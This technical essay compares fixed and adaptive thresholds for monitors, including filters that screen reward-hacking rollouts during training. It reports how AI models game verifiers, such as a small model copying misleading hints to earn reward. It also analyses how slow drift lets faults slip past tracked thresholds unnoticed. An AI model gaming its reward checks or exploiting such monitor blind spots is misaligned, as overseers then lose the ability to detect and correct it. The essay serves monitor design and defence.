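Atarmla simulated this with normal noise, a 10% target and $\eta = 0.05$. A rise of one standard deviation produced 20 extra alarms and a rise of three produced 60, matching the formula exactly in all 50 runs. A rise of 0.53, which isn't a multiple of $\eta$, produced between 10 and 11. If a filter updated its threshold after every rollout, the 20 extra alarms would all arrive within a few batches of 256. A developer who checked the flagged share a day later would find it back on target.

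Slow drift is harder to notice. If scores climb by $c$ per item, the threshold has to climb by $c$ per item as well, and each alarm beyond the target rate raises it by $\eta$. The alarm rate therefore settles at

$$\alpha + \frac{c}{\eta},$$

no matter how far the scores have already climbed. The formula holds until the rate reaches 100%, at $c = \eta(1-\alpha)$, and beyond that speed the scores outrun the threshold. The simulated rates matched it:

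| Rise per 1,000 items, in standard deviations | Alarm rate (target 10%) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 26% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 40 | 90% |
| 50 | 100% |

In another simulation, a sudden rise of four standard deviations briefly pushed the alarm rate to 26%, while a gradual rise of eight never pushed it above 14%.

A patient developer can still detect such a drift from the alarm rate, because on stable data a tracker's alarm rate varies less than it would if the alarms were independent. Each alarm raises the threshold and makes the next one less likely. At a 10% rate, independent alarms would give a standard deviation of about 1.06 percentage points across windows of 800 items. Atarmla derives a standard deviation of 0.40 points for the tracker, and simulations agreed with the formula to within 2.7% over twelve combinations of step size and window length. A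 detector calibrated as if the alarms were independent reacted when the rate in a window passed 13.2%, while a correctly calibrated one reacted at 12.0%. Neither gave a false alert in 40 drift-free runs. When a drift raised the average rate to 11.2%, the correctly calibrated detector caught it in all 40 runs and the other one in none. The other detector caught the drift in 12% of runs when the average rate rose to 11.6%, and in 97% when it rose to 12%.

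These formulas describe one update rule applied to one score per item. The simulations run the same rule on artificial noise, so they check the algebra, not how a trained model behaves. Adaptive conformal inference and sliding-window quantiles follow the formulas only approximately. The exact counts also assume independent noise and a fault that raises every score equally, whereas reward hacking would more likely raise the scores of only some rollouts. The cancellation still applies in that case, so the number of extra alarms is the total change in the threshold divided by $\eta$. In the earlier example, hacks that made up 4.3% of a batch raised the 5% cutoff by half a standard deviation. With $\eta = 0.05$, a tracked threshold would produce only about ten extra alarms in total after the hacks appeared.

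### Drift that no monitor can tell from a fault

Atarmla proves that some of the lost evidence is unrecoverable by any rule, even one better than the tracker, as long as the monitor has to tolerate harmless drift.

Suppose harmless drift can move scores up or down by as much as $v$ per item, and the monitor must keep its false-alarm probability at or below $\alpha$ throughout. In one possible run, harmless drift raises scores at speed $v$. In another, harmless drift lowers them at speed $v$ while a fault raises them at $2v$. The monitor receives the same scores in both runs, so it raises an alarm with the same probability, at most $\alpha$. Faults with speeds up to $2v$ are therefore undetectable in the worst case, however large they eventually become, and even a longer record or a better test doesn't help.

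The result depends on what counts as tolerable. If harmless drift could only push scores upwards, the same argument would show only that faults up to speed $v$ are invisible, because a faster fault would have no downward drift to cancel. The result is also worst-case, so a developer with good reason to think that a fast harmless decline is unlikely may be able to detect a fault that is invisible under the theorem. For faults just outside the invisible set, Atarmla shows that, under normal noise, the distance between the observed path and the nearest harmless one limits the chance of detection.

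With a tracked threshold, a developer may unintentionally choose how fast a drift it tolerates. Suppose the team treats a run as normal whenever the flagged share stays within one percentage point of the target. With $\eta = 0.05$, this rule accepts any drift slower than 0.0005 standard deviations per item. If the team also requires every later check to raise few false alarms on such runs, those checks cannot detect faults that shift scores by up to 0.001 standard deviations per item, which adds up to ten standard deviations over 10,000 items. A smaller $\eta$ reduces the range of drift that the checks miss, but the threshold then takes longer to recover from legitimate changes.

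### Comparing scores with a frozen reference

Drift detectors can also be relative or absolute. A conformal test martingale ranks each new score among the earlier ones and bets against the hypothesis that they all come from one distribution. Its value represents a gambler's wealth, which grows when the ranks are surprising under that hypothesis. In the classical version, every new score then joins the reference pool. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes how, after a shift, the new scores gradually fill the pool and make later ones look typical. A batch quantile is the extreme case because its whole reference is the current batch.

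Comparing every score with a frozen reference set solves this problem but creates statistical ones. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) points out that using the same set repeatedly makes the ranks depend on each other, as with conformal p-values that share a calibration set. Some methods therefore add a penalty for error in the reference set. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compares scores with those of 500 harmless examples. It describes its false-alarm guarantee as only nominal, because it doesn't prove that the required conditions hold when the set is reused. Its false-alarm test also drew the simulated stream from those same 500 scores, so it doesn't show how the detector would behave on new harmless prompts. A frozen reference also treats every shift as suspicious, which Atarmla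 notes is no use when some drift is legitimate. Some drift is legitimate during training, because training is supposed to change the policy.

Detecting a change also doesn't show that it is harmful. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows that conformal martingales don't generally distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones. If a harmful shift is present from the first observation, the martingales never grow, because there is no earlier data to contrast it with.

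With labels, a developer can keep a fixed threshold and test whether it still works. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, do this with another betting scheme. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the filter makes an error on labelled item $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\epsilon$ be the highest acceptable error rate. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and after $t$ labels has

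$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \big(1 + \lambda_i (z_i - \epsilon)\big),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet. If the error rate never exceeds $\epsilon$, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. Take $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a constant bet of 2. Each error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.8. If the true error rate has risen to 50%, the wealth reaches 10 after about six labels at its typical growth rate. If it has only risen to 20%, this takes about 84.

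Timans and colleagues show that an extension of adaptive conformal inference adds up the same differences, $z_i - \epsilon$, but uses them to adjust the threshold instead of accumulating them as evidence. In their test, a long quiet period shrinks the wealth and delays the response to a later problem. A sliding window shortens the delay but makes false alarms more likely. The test also doesn't determine which threshold to use next, and it requires a steady supply of labels.

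### When the filter shapes the policy

The formulas for a step and a ramp assume that drift comes from outside, but in training the filter causes part of the drift. A simple model shows how this feedback differs between designs. In the model, every item is good, and scores start out normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In each round, the filter drops every item that scores above its threshold, and the policy's next scores are normally distributed with the mean and standard deviation of the scores that remain.

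With a 5% quantile rule, the first round lowers the mean by 0.11 and shrinks the standard deviation to 0.90. The next round drops the top 5% of the new distribution and shrinks the standard deviation by the same factor. A fixed threshold of 1.64 has the same effect in the first round, but fewer scores reach it in later rounds.

| After round | Quantile rule: mean | Standard deviation | Flagged in that round | Fixed rule: mean | Standard deviation | Flagged in that round |
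|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.11 | 0.90 | 5% | −0.11 | 0.90 | 5% |
| 5 | −0.44 | 0.59 | 5% | −0.24 | 0.76 | 0.8% |
| 10 | −0.71 | 0.35 | 5% | −0.29 | 0.69 | 0.3% |

The quantile rule keeps cutting until the policy has collapsed to a single score, 1.08 below the original mean. The fixed rule never stops entirely, because a normal distribution always has a tail, but after 100 rounds it flags about 0.01% of items and the standard deviation is still around 0.55. A tracked threshold would also keep cutting, because it has to flag 5% of items in the long run, but it can fall by at most $\eta\alpha$ per update.

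This may make the fixed threshold look better than it is, because nothing in the model pushes scores up. Suppose instead that training raises the mean score by 0.2 per round, perhaps because hacking earns reward, and that exploration keeps the standard deviation at 1. The quantile rule lowers the mean by 0.11 each round, so the mean rises by 0.09 per round without limit. The fixed rule lowers the mean more as more scores cross its threshold, and the rise stops when the rule flags about 10% of items. If the upward drift is harmless, however, the fixed rule counteracts legitimate learning.

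The refitting step resembles a model that trains only to imitate its own surviving outputs. In reinforcement learning, screening removes a rollout's gradient, but rewards still determine how the policy moves, so the spread needn't shrink by 10% per round. The filter matters for learning only if the scores are related to something the policy can change.

Early misses can also have lasting effects. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check such as a test suite decides the reward. In one example, a single prompt has three possible responses: a correct one, a hack that the verifier accepts, and one that it rejects. Training increases the hack's share of the accepted responses whenever the hack is already more likely than the correct response. If a filter lets hacking become more likely than correct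 responses, ordinary reward training then makes the problem worse.

### What the training record can't settle

Moya and colleagues prove a limit on how well a developer can adjust the threshold by studying the run itself. They assume a record that contains every prompt, response, verifier reward, parameter and gradient, but no information about correctness apart from the verifier's decisions. They compare a world where every response the verifier accepts is correct with one where some accepted responses are hacks. The runs in both worlds start from the same policy with the same random choices. At each step, the policy produces the same response, the verifier gives it the same reward, and the optimizer makes the same update, so the two records stay identical.

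Any monitor that uses only this record therefore raises an alarm equally often in both worlds. Knowing that hacks exist doesn't help to find them, because for any monitor and any accepted response, some labelling consistent with the record makes the monitor wrong about that response at least half the time. No correction that relies on the record can guarantee to make hacks rarer without sometimes making correct responses rarer, because hacks and correct responses could swap roles without changing the record.

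If the monitor uses no outside information about correctness, the record includes the flagged share, the path of the threshold and the histogram of scores. A new cluster of high-scoring rollouts that pass the tests may be a hack or an unusual but valid method, and no one can tell which from these numbers. An adaptive threshold reacts the same way in both cases.

The theorem doesn't cover every monitor. A probe trained on labelled hacks uses outside information, as does a judge with knowledge of the task's requirements, and Moya and colleagues say that knowledge of the task can rule out some of the alternative worlds. Their proof also requires a guarantee to hold in every world consistent with the record, including far-fetched ones. But when the policy begins to do something new, somebody has to check whether the probe's old labels still apply, which is again a question about correctness.

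Checking fairly few responses may be enough to keep a model from exploiting its verifier. Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace digits in a sequence, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that ended correctly but was otherwise wrong, so copying it earned the reward. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of test responses, but only 2.2% were correct. They then audited accepted responses to find out which were truly correct, and used the results to train the policy away from hacks. Auditing every accepted response raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%. The task was artificial and the audits were always right, so a quarter may not be the right share elsewhere. Random selection still matters for a filter, because auditing only the items it flags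 measures precision but can't measure recall, since the items it missed are all among those that passed.

### Is a changing threshold always better?

*Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies drift detectors, which retrain a classifier when some statistic crosses a threshold. It proves that no single threshold is best for every stream, and that the best changing threshold does at least as well as the best fixed one. These results appear to favour adaptive thresholds, but they apply to filters only by analogy, because a drift detector's threshold controls when to retrain, not which items to drop.

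The longer version, *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025), uses two data streams to prove that no single threshold is best for every stream. In the first, the data switch permanently to a new pattern, and a sensitive threshold is best because the classifier should retrain at once. In the second, the new pattern lasts for one observation before the old one returns, so the same threshold triggers two unnecessary retrainings. With a higher threshold, the classifier would make one mistake and not retrain. A drift detector with no delay and no false alarms can therefore still reduce accuracy.

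This rules out a single threshold for all runs, but not a good fixed threshold for a particular run. Similarly, a filter's threshold should rise in a run where the scores of good items rise, but stay where it is in a run where bad items appear in the same score range. No fixed number suits both runs. If the scores look the same, an adaptive rule can't suit both either, because it makes the same adjustment in each.

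The proof that changing thresholds do better divides the stream into segments with one drift each and uses the best fixed threshold for each segment. This does at least as well as keeping one threshold throughout, and strictly better unless a single value is best in every segment. That changing thresholds do at least as well is true almost by definition, since the theorem's definition of a changing threshold includes one that never moves.

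The construction picks each threshold with hindsight, so it doesn't show that any rule can find those thresholds during a run. A batch quantile or a tracked threshold is just one way to vary the threshold, and it could do worse than a fixed one without contradicting the theorem. The proof also adds up results across segments, which assumes that the threshold in one segment doesn't affect the next. That assumption fails when the filter shapes the policy. For example, a loose threshold might give the best reward over the first 100 steps but teach the policy a hack that dominates the remaining 300.

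Lu and colleagues offer a practical algorithm that, after an alarm, runs three copies of the classifier side by side for a few steps: one that retrained slightly earlier, one that retrains now and one that doesn't retrain. It then moves the threshold towards the value that would have produced the most accurate copy. On a set of airline-delay records, this cut one detector's alarms from 36 to 3 and raised accuracy from 48.6% to 58.3%. Comparing the copies' accuracy requires labelled data, so a developer without correctness labels for the rollouts couldn't use the algorithm to set a filter's threshold.

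## Tests on anomaly-detection streams

Anomaly-detection benchmarks contain recorded streams, such as server metrics or spacecraft telemetry, in which the faults are labelled. Researchers can count how many faults a threshold rule catches and how many false alarms it raises. Many combine precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that catches no faults.

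### Percentiles and unknown base rates

Smits (2026), in *Cross-Resolution Analytic Four-Type Interpretable Isolation Forest (CRAFTIIF)*, tested a detector on the 19 datasets of a benchmark called mTSBench, where the share of anomalous readings ranges from 0.1% to 69.2%. The benchmark's standard protocol puts the threshold at a fixed 7.5% quantile. If a rule flags the top 7.5% of readings in every dataset, even a perfect ranking can do no better than this:

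| Dataset | Anomalous readings | Precision, at most | Recall, at most | F1, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card transactions | 0.1% | 1.3% | 100% | 0.03 |
| Server metrics | 8.0% | 100% | 94% | 0.97 |
| Room occupancy | 18.0% | 100% | 42% | 0.59 |
| Spacecraft telemetry | 37.9% | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Network traffic | 69.2% | 100% | 11% | 0.20 |

The preset share suits the server data only because it happens to be close to that data's base rate of anomalies. Base rates commonly vary widely between datasets. *Benchmarking Inductive Biases for Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses five datasets with base rates from 4.2% to 72.2%.

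Smits compared two thresholds for the same detector. The first is fixed at the 99th percentile of the training scores. The second adapts to the test scores without using labels. It finds the cut that divides the scores into the two most compact groups (Otsu's method, from image processing) and uses this cut if it explains more than 75% of the variance. If the cut explains less than 40%, the rule instead flags 1.2 times the share of scores that are far above the median, with a minimum of 1.5% and a maximum of 56%. Between 40% and 75%, it uses the Otsu cut but caps the flagged share.

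The adaptive threshold raised the mean F1 from 0.142 to 0.228. F1 rose from 0.000 to 0.666 on room occupancy and from 0.019 to 0.295 on spacecraft telemetry. Smits attributes the room-occupancy score of zero to over-flagging, but flagging every reading in that dataset would give an F1 of about 0.31, so the fixed threshold must have been too high. Perhaps the training data contained anomalies, or scores fell afterwards. With clean, representative training data, a threshold at the 99th percentile would flag about 1% of normal readings, whatever the base rate of anomalies.

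The adaptive rule failed on the network traffic, with an F1 below 0.1 despite an AUROC of 0.927. Flagging everything would have given an F1 of 0.82. Most of the training data was attack traffic, so the detector had learned to treat attacks as normal. The rule also needs all the test scores before it can set a threshold, and an online filter doesn't have them.

Fixed significance levels can let too many false alarms through when anomalies are rare. Shiraishi and colleagues simulated a sensor that normally fires in 10% of time slots and more often during an anomaly. After each frame of 50 slots, the detector calculates a likelihood ratio that grows as the firing rate looks less normal. The target was for at most 10% of alarms to be false, but a fixed rule that raised an alarm whenever the ratio exceeded 10 missed this target when anomalies were rare. With these settings, the ratio exceeds 10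 when the sensor fires at least 11 times, which happens in 0.9% of normal frames. If 5% of frames are anomalous, 1,000 frames produce about 9 false alarms and 38 true ones, so 19% of alarms are false. If only 1% are anomalous, more than half of alarms are false.

Their adaptive rule requires a ratio of about 1,000 after a long quiet spell and becomes more lenient for a while after each alarm. This follows the logic of Benjamini–Hochberg, whereas a tracked threshold rises after each alarm. The adaptive rule met the target at every anomaly rate they tried, but it caught fewer anomalies than the fixed rule. The theorem behind it requires the ratio to average at most 1 on normal frames. Because the paper uses the same 50 slots to estimate the firing rate and to run the test, its ratio is never below 1 and often above it, so the support for this version comes from the simulation and not the theorem.

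### Extreme-value thresholds

Extreme-value methods reduce the amount of data that a strict threshold needs. They learn the shape of the tail from scores that are merely high, then extrapolate. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, use the most common version, called peaks over threshold:

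1. Find the 98th percentile of the calibration scores, $u$.
2. Subtract $u$ from every score above it, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to these excesses. It has a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\xi$, and a larger $\xi$ means a heavier tail.
3. Choose a target exceedance rate $\alpha$ and calculate the threshold:

$$T = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{p_u}{\alpha}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right],$$

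where $p_u$ is the share of scores above $u$, here 2%. When $\xi$ is close to zero, the formula becomes $T = u + \sigma\log(p_u/\alpha)$. *FourStat* (2026) describes a relative of this method that divides the training data into blocks and fits a distribution to the highest score in each.

An invented example with $u = 7$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ shows how the choice of target matters:

| Target exceedance rate | Threshold if $\xi = 0$ | Threshold if $\xi = 0.2$ |
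|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.35 | 7.37 |
| 0.1% | 8.50 | 9.05 |
| One in a million | 12.0 | 22.6 |

An error of 0.2 in the shape hardly matters at 1%, but it nearly doubles the threshold at one in a million.

*Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) tested the method on seven labelled datasets, using only normal data to set the threshold. The splits were random, so the tests didn't cover drift. With a 1% target, the false-positive rate on held-out data was between 0.96% and 1.14% on the five datasets with at most 16 features, 1.8% on one with 36 features, and 4.1% on one with 64. With a 0.1% target, the rate on the 64-feature dataset was 1.2%, twelve times the target. The paper attributes the excess false positives to its density model, which fits poorly in high dimensions. Accurate calibration didn't guarantee useful detection. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the 1% threshold caught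 19% of the anomalies and the 0.1% threshold caught 1%.

SPOT, a version for streams, fits the tail on an initial stretch of scores and then updates the threshold as new scores arrive. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) excludes this initial stretch from its reported results, so they don't include errors a monitor might make during that stretch.

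Alcarria and colleagues refit the tail every month, with a 1% target. Each new threshold is 95% the old one and 5% the new estimate, and it can't change by more than 5%. After a sudden shift, the threshold would take about 14 months to move halfway to the new estimate. They fixed all these settings beforehand without using labels. Counted by event, precision was 85% and recall 41% on one European Space Agency mission, and 72% and 62% on a second. The method flagged 2.3% of normal readings on the first mission and 19.9% on the second, compared with the 1% target. The researchers say the target is not a guaranteed false-positive rate.

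### Thresholds with a margin of error

Sun, Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy (2024), in *Online Adaptive Anomaly Thresholding with Confidence Sequences*, replace the single threshold with an interval. They define an anomaly as a score above a chosen quantile of the current distribution, such as the 99th percentile. For each new score, their method goes through these steps:

1. From the scores since the last detected change, calculate an interval that should contain the true quantile. A confidence sequence is a series of such intervals that are, with high probability, all correct at once, so checking after every score doesn't invalidate them.
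2. Flag the new score if it is above the interval, pass it if it is below, and abstain if it is inside.
3. Compare intervals calculated from earlier and later parts of the data. If they have no value in common, the quantile must have moved, so discard the old scores and start again.

The interval narrows as scores accumulate. On a stable stream of length $T$, the number of abstentions grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, so their share shrinks. Sun and colleagues also prove that some abstention is unavoidable, because a rule that always decides can make on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ mistakes even on a stable stream.

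One study compared four rules on 1,000 simulated streams of 2,000 scores each, with 1% of scores anomalous by definition. DSPOT is a version of SPOT for drifting data.

| Rule | Abstentions, stable | Mistakes, stable | Abstentions, shifting | Mistakes, shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence sequence | 12% | 0 | 33% | 5 |
| Fixed after a warm-up | 30% | 5 | 30% | 195 |
| DSPOT | 15% | 9 | 15% | 225 |
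| Tracked quantile | 0% | 4 | 0% | 219 |

On the shifting streams, the two adaptive baselines made slightly more mistakes than the fixed threshold. The scores jumped to a new distribution about every 300 items, which left the baselines little time to adjust. The confidence-sequence method did much better, but it left a third of the scores undecided. With earlier data from similar distributions, it left 19% undecided and made 2 mistakes.

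These tests favour relative thresholds by design, because when the top 1% is anomalous by definition, every shift is harmless and the base rate is always known. Two datasets with independent labels showed smaller gains. On forest-cover data, the method made 645 mistakes, compared with 1,603 for a static threshold with equal abstention, and F1 rose from 0.33 to 0.39. On mammography data, F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.51.

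Sun and colleagues also ran the rules on nearly 200 million anomaly scores from two cloud services, aiming to flag one in a million. DSPOT, which they initialized on 500 scores per stream, flagged 2.9% and 3.9%. Their method flagged between 0.005% and 0.008%, at least 50 times the target, and abstained on 10% to 14%. Its guarantees assume independent scores and abrupt, well-separated changes, but policy drift is often gradual and rollouts for the same prompt may be related.

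### Weighted averages and contaminated baselines

An exponentially weighted baseline is simpler. It keeps a running mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ of the scores, and flags a new score $s_t$ if it is too far above the mean:

$$s_t > \mu_{t-1} + \kappa\sqrt{v_{t-1}}.$$

It then updates both statistics:

$$\mu_t = (1-a)\mu_{t-1} + a s_t, \qquad v_t = (1-a)v_{t-1} + a(s_t - \mu_{t-1})^2.$$

The constant $a$ determines how fast old scores lose influence. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains why a relative baseline can be useful. The system protects software that tracks objects in a vehicle's camera images from attacks that overload it with phantom objects. Twelve tracked objects would be a lot on an empty road but normal at a busy junction.

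Anomalies that enter the baseline raise the threshold, a problem called **contamination** that also affects z-scores on a single batch. Suppose a baseline has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with $\kappa = 3$ and $a = 0.05$, and a fault produces a run of scores of 4. The first score exceeds the threshold of 3 and triggers an alarm. The update then raises the mean to 0.2 and the standard deviation to 1.32, so the threshold becomes 4.17 and the rest of the fault passes unflagged. With $a = 0.01$, the threshold takes five scores, instead of one, to rise above 4. *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) warns that ordinary noise can also move a time-varying threshold needlessly and reduce detection.

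The usual remedy is a gate that lets only normal-looking scores update the baseline. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues, 2026) uses two cutoffs. Scores above the higher one trigger an alarm, and only scores below the lower one update the baseline. With a gate, the threshold in the example stays at 3 and the monitor flags the whole fault. Gu and colleagues say that their gate limits contamination by obvious attacks. Anomalies that score below the gate still shift the baseline, so a slow enough fault can move the threshold along with it, as in the drift that Atarmla proved undetectable.

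A gate can also prevent the monitor from adapting to a legitimate change. If healthy scores in the example jump from around 0 to around 8, almost none pass the gate, so the baseline never moves and nearly every later reading triggers an alarm. After a smaller jump, the baseline moves, but only the lowest of the new scores update it.

Jensen and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the operating condition, such as a motor's load, is known and that the machine is healthy just after the condition changes. Their method keeps a separate baseline for each condition. Kim, Mok and colleagues (2026), in *CANDI*, instead try to recover the good items that the monitor flagged. Their method treats flagged readings as probable false positives if their internal representations resemble those of high-scoring normal readings from a validation set. It uses these probable false positives, along with some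 unflagged readings, to update a small add-on to the detector.

They compared this with M2N2, an earlier method that updates the detector only on readings it judges normal. On one server dataset, with the threshold at the top 5% of validation scores, F1 was 0.316 without adaptation, 0.311 with M2N2 and 0.512 with the new method. But on another server with a stricter threshold, M2N2 reached 0.662 and the new method only 0.107. Kim and colleagues picked these servers because their normal behaviour shifted noticeably, so the gains may be larger than on typical data.

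Recovering false positives reintroduces contamination. On one server, 497 of the 4,332 supposed false positives were real anomalies. These made up 11% of the recovered readings but more than half of the 943 anomalies in the stream. AUROC still rose from 0.719 to 0.867. If a training filter made the same mistake, the policy would learn the behaviour the filter was supposed to remove.

### Tuning and flattering metrics

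An adaptive rule can look better than a fixed threshold simply because it flags more readings. In *Segmented Confidence Sequences and Multi-Scale Adaptive Confidence Segments*, Li and Gautam (2025) compared a fixed threshold at the 99th percentile of training errors with two adaptive designs, one that sets separate limits for different segments of the data and one that combines limits from several window lengths. They used test data from semiconductor manufacturing, with 143 faults and 1,620 good readings.

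| Rule | Faults caught | False alarms | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 99th percentile | 6 | 12 | 0.7% | 33% | 0.07 |
| Several windows, 99% setting | 30 | 81 | 5.0% | 27% | 0.24 |
| Separate segments, 95% setting | 43 | 183 | 11.3% | 19% | 0.23 |

Both adaptive rules more than tripled F1, but one raised nearly seven times as many false alarms as the fixed threshold and the other about 15 times as many. The comparison doesn't include a lower fixed threshold, which would also have caught more faults, so it can't separate the benefit of adapting from the effect of a looser cutoff. The confidence settings are also misleading, since the 99% setting puts the limits 1.8 standard deviations from the mean, and 7% of normally distributed scores would fall outside them.

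A monitor can have high precision and still flag many of the good items if most test items are bad. Jensen and colleagues report a precision of 94.1%, a recall of 99.7% and an accuracy of 94.0% in their hardest test on one set of motor data. These figures imply that about 91% of the test windows were faulty and that the monitor flagged roughly 60% of the healthy ones. In a training run where 1% of rollouts were bad, the same error rates would give a precision below 2%.

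Labels can also influence a detector's settings. Jensen and colleagues chose theirs by searching for the best F1 on validation data. That requires labelled faults, although their protocol reserves all faults for the final evaluation on two of the three datasets. Smits used one configuration for all 19 datasets, but recommends 500 random features per group because that number gave the highest F1 on the same benchmark. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) explains that another benchmark, TSB-AD, divides its 1,070 series into separate lists for tuning and evaluation. Tuning on a separate list still requires labelled anomalies, and a developer watching for a new kind of reward hack has none. Alcarria and colleagues fixed their settings in advance, which is closer to that developer's situation.

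### What carries over to training filters

The contamination problem in anomaly detection applies directly to rollout filters. A filter that sets its threshold from recent rollouts will become more lenient as hacks become common. If it updates only on rollouts that look clean, it may keep rejecting a legitimate new way of solving problems and so prevent the policy from learning it.

Most benchmarks leave out this feedback. *TrackShield* is a partial exception, because it deletes tracked objects and limits how many the software processes, which changes the counts it monitors. Gu and colleagues therefore exclude from the baseline any frames processed while a limit was in force. A training filter can't do the same, because it influences every later batch. Gu and colleagues also keep a hard cap on the workload that doesn't depend on the baseline, so a contaminated baseline can't disable the whole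 defence.

Abstention carries over to filtering only if a slower judge or a person can review the undecided items. Otherwise the filter has to keep or drop them, which brings back the mistakes that abstention avoided.

Separate baselines for different conditions seem more promising. On a motor dataset with 14 speeds, Jensen and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of at least 0.86 at every speed, but only 0.68 when they pooled the scores, because healthy scores differed between speeds. With a threshold for each speed, it caught 95% of faults and flagged about 16% of healthy windows. A low pooled AUROC can come from mixing groups, and relative thresholds within each group can fix that. For a training filter, the groups might be coding and mathematics prompts. Early rollouts could supply the healthy baseline if the model doesn't hack before training, as in Wong and colleagues' coding runs. This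 baseline would not help to judge a later change in scores, because the policy may have changed by learning to hack.

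## Experiments on filtering training data

In pseudo-labelling, a form of self-training, a classifier trains on its own most confident guesses about unlabelled images. This creates feedback that most anomaly-detection benchmarks leave out. Researchers have directly compared fixed and relative cutoffs for pseudo-labelling, using the same data and the same network. Confidence runs in the opposite direction to a monitor's score, since high confidence is a reason to keep an image. A confidence cutoff of 0.95 therefore flags an image when the classifier's doubt, one minus its confidence, is above 0.05.

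### Confidence cutoffs for pseudo-labels

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, used a fixed cutoff of 0.95. The classifier first predicts the class of a lightly altered copy of an image, for example one shifted by a few pixels. If its top class has a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes the image's label, and the classifier trains to predict it from a heavily distorted copy. The loss on a batch of $M$ unlabelled images is

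$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big(\max_c p_i(c) \ge 0.95\big)\, H(\hat{y}_i, p'_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the prediction on the light copy, $\hat{y}_i$ its top class, $p'_i$ the prediction on the distorted copy and $H$ the cross-entropy. The sum is divided by $M$, not by the number of images kept, so unlabelled data has little influence while few images pass.

Few unlabelled examples pass the fixed threshold early in training, and more pass as the classifier becomes confident. The flagged share therefore changes a lot, but this may be useful. Other methods gradually raise the weight of the unlabelled data on a schedule. Sohn and colleagues found that they didn't need a schedule, and suggest that the threshold already provides a curriculum.

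A purely relative rule sets no minimum confidence. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) describes one that sorts the unlabelled images by confidence, labels the top $k$%, retrains and repeats until every image has a label. The first round accepts $k$% of the guesses even if the classifier is barely better than chance, and the last round accepts the guesses with the lowest confidence.

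Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, objected that a cutoff of 0.95 ignores too much data early on, especially from classes that are hard to learn. Their method gives each class its own cutoff. Let $n_t(c)$ be the number of unlabelled images that the classifier has assigned to class $c$ with confidence above 0.95. After a warm-up period, the cutoff for class $c$ is

$$0.95 \cdot \frac{\beta}{2-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{n_t(c)}{\max_{c'} n_t(c')}.$$

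If the best-learned class has 5,000 confident images and another has 2,500, then $\beta$ is 0.5 and the second class gets a cutoff of about 0.32. As the second class catches up, its cutoff rises towards 0.95. The table gives some of the error rates. CIFAR and STL-10 contain small photographs of objects and animals, and SVHN contains digits from house numbers.

| Dataset and number of labels | Fixed cutoff (FixMatch) | Cutoff per class (FlexMatch) |
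|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 7.47% | 4.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 4.21% | 4.19% |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 46.42% | 39.94% |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 22.20% | 21.90% |
| STL-10, 40 | 35.97% | 29.15% |
| SVHN, 40 | 3.81% | 8.19% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 1.96% | 6.72% |

The adaptive cutoff helps most when labels are scarce and hardly matters when there are thousands. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it more than doubles the error, probably because some digits are much rarer than others. The method lowers the cutoff for classes with few confident images, on the assumption that they are hard to learn. If a digit is simply rare, the lower cutoff lets in images of other digits. Zhang and colleagues note that their count of confident images measures learning progress when the unlabelled classes are about equally common.

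These differences are also smaller than they look. Zhang and colleagues report the lowest error rate from any checkpoint in a run, but a developer without test labels couldn't identify that checkpoint. Sohn and colleagues had measured an error of 13.81% with the same fixed rule and 40 CIFAR-10 labels, compared with 7.47% in the later implementation. That gap is more than twice the gap between the two rules.

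### How much of the gain is extra data?

*SoftMatch* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) defines separate measures for the quantity and quality of pseudo-labels. Quantity is the average weight that unlabelled items receive in training, and quality is the weighted share of pseudo-labels that are correct. With a hard cutoff, these are the share of data kept and its label accuracy. In a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes and four labelled points, a high fixed cutoff excluded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels. FlexMatch kept more, but about 16% of the pseudo-labels it used were wrong.

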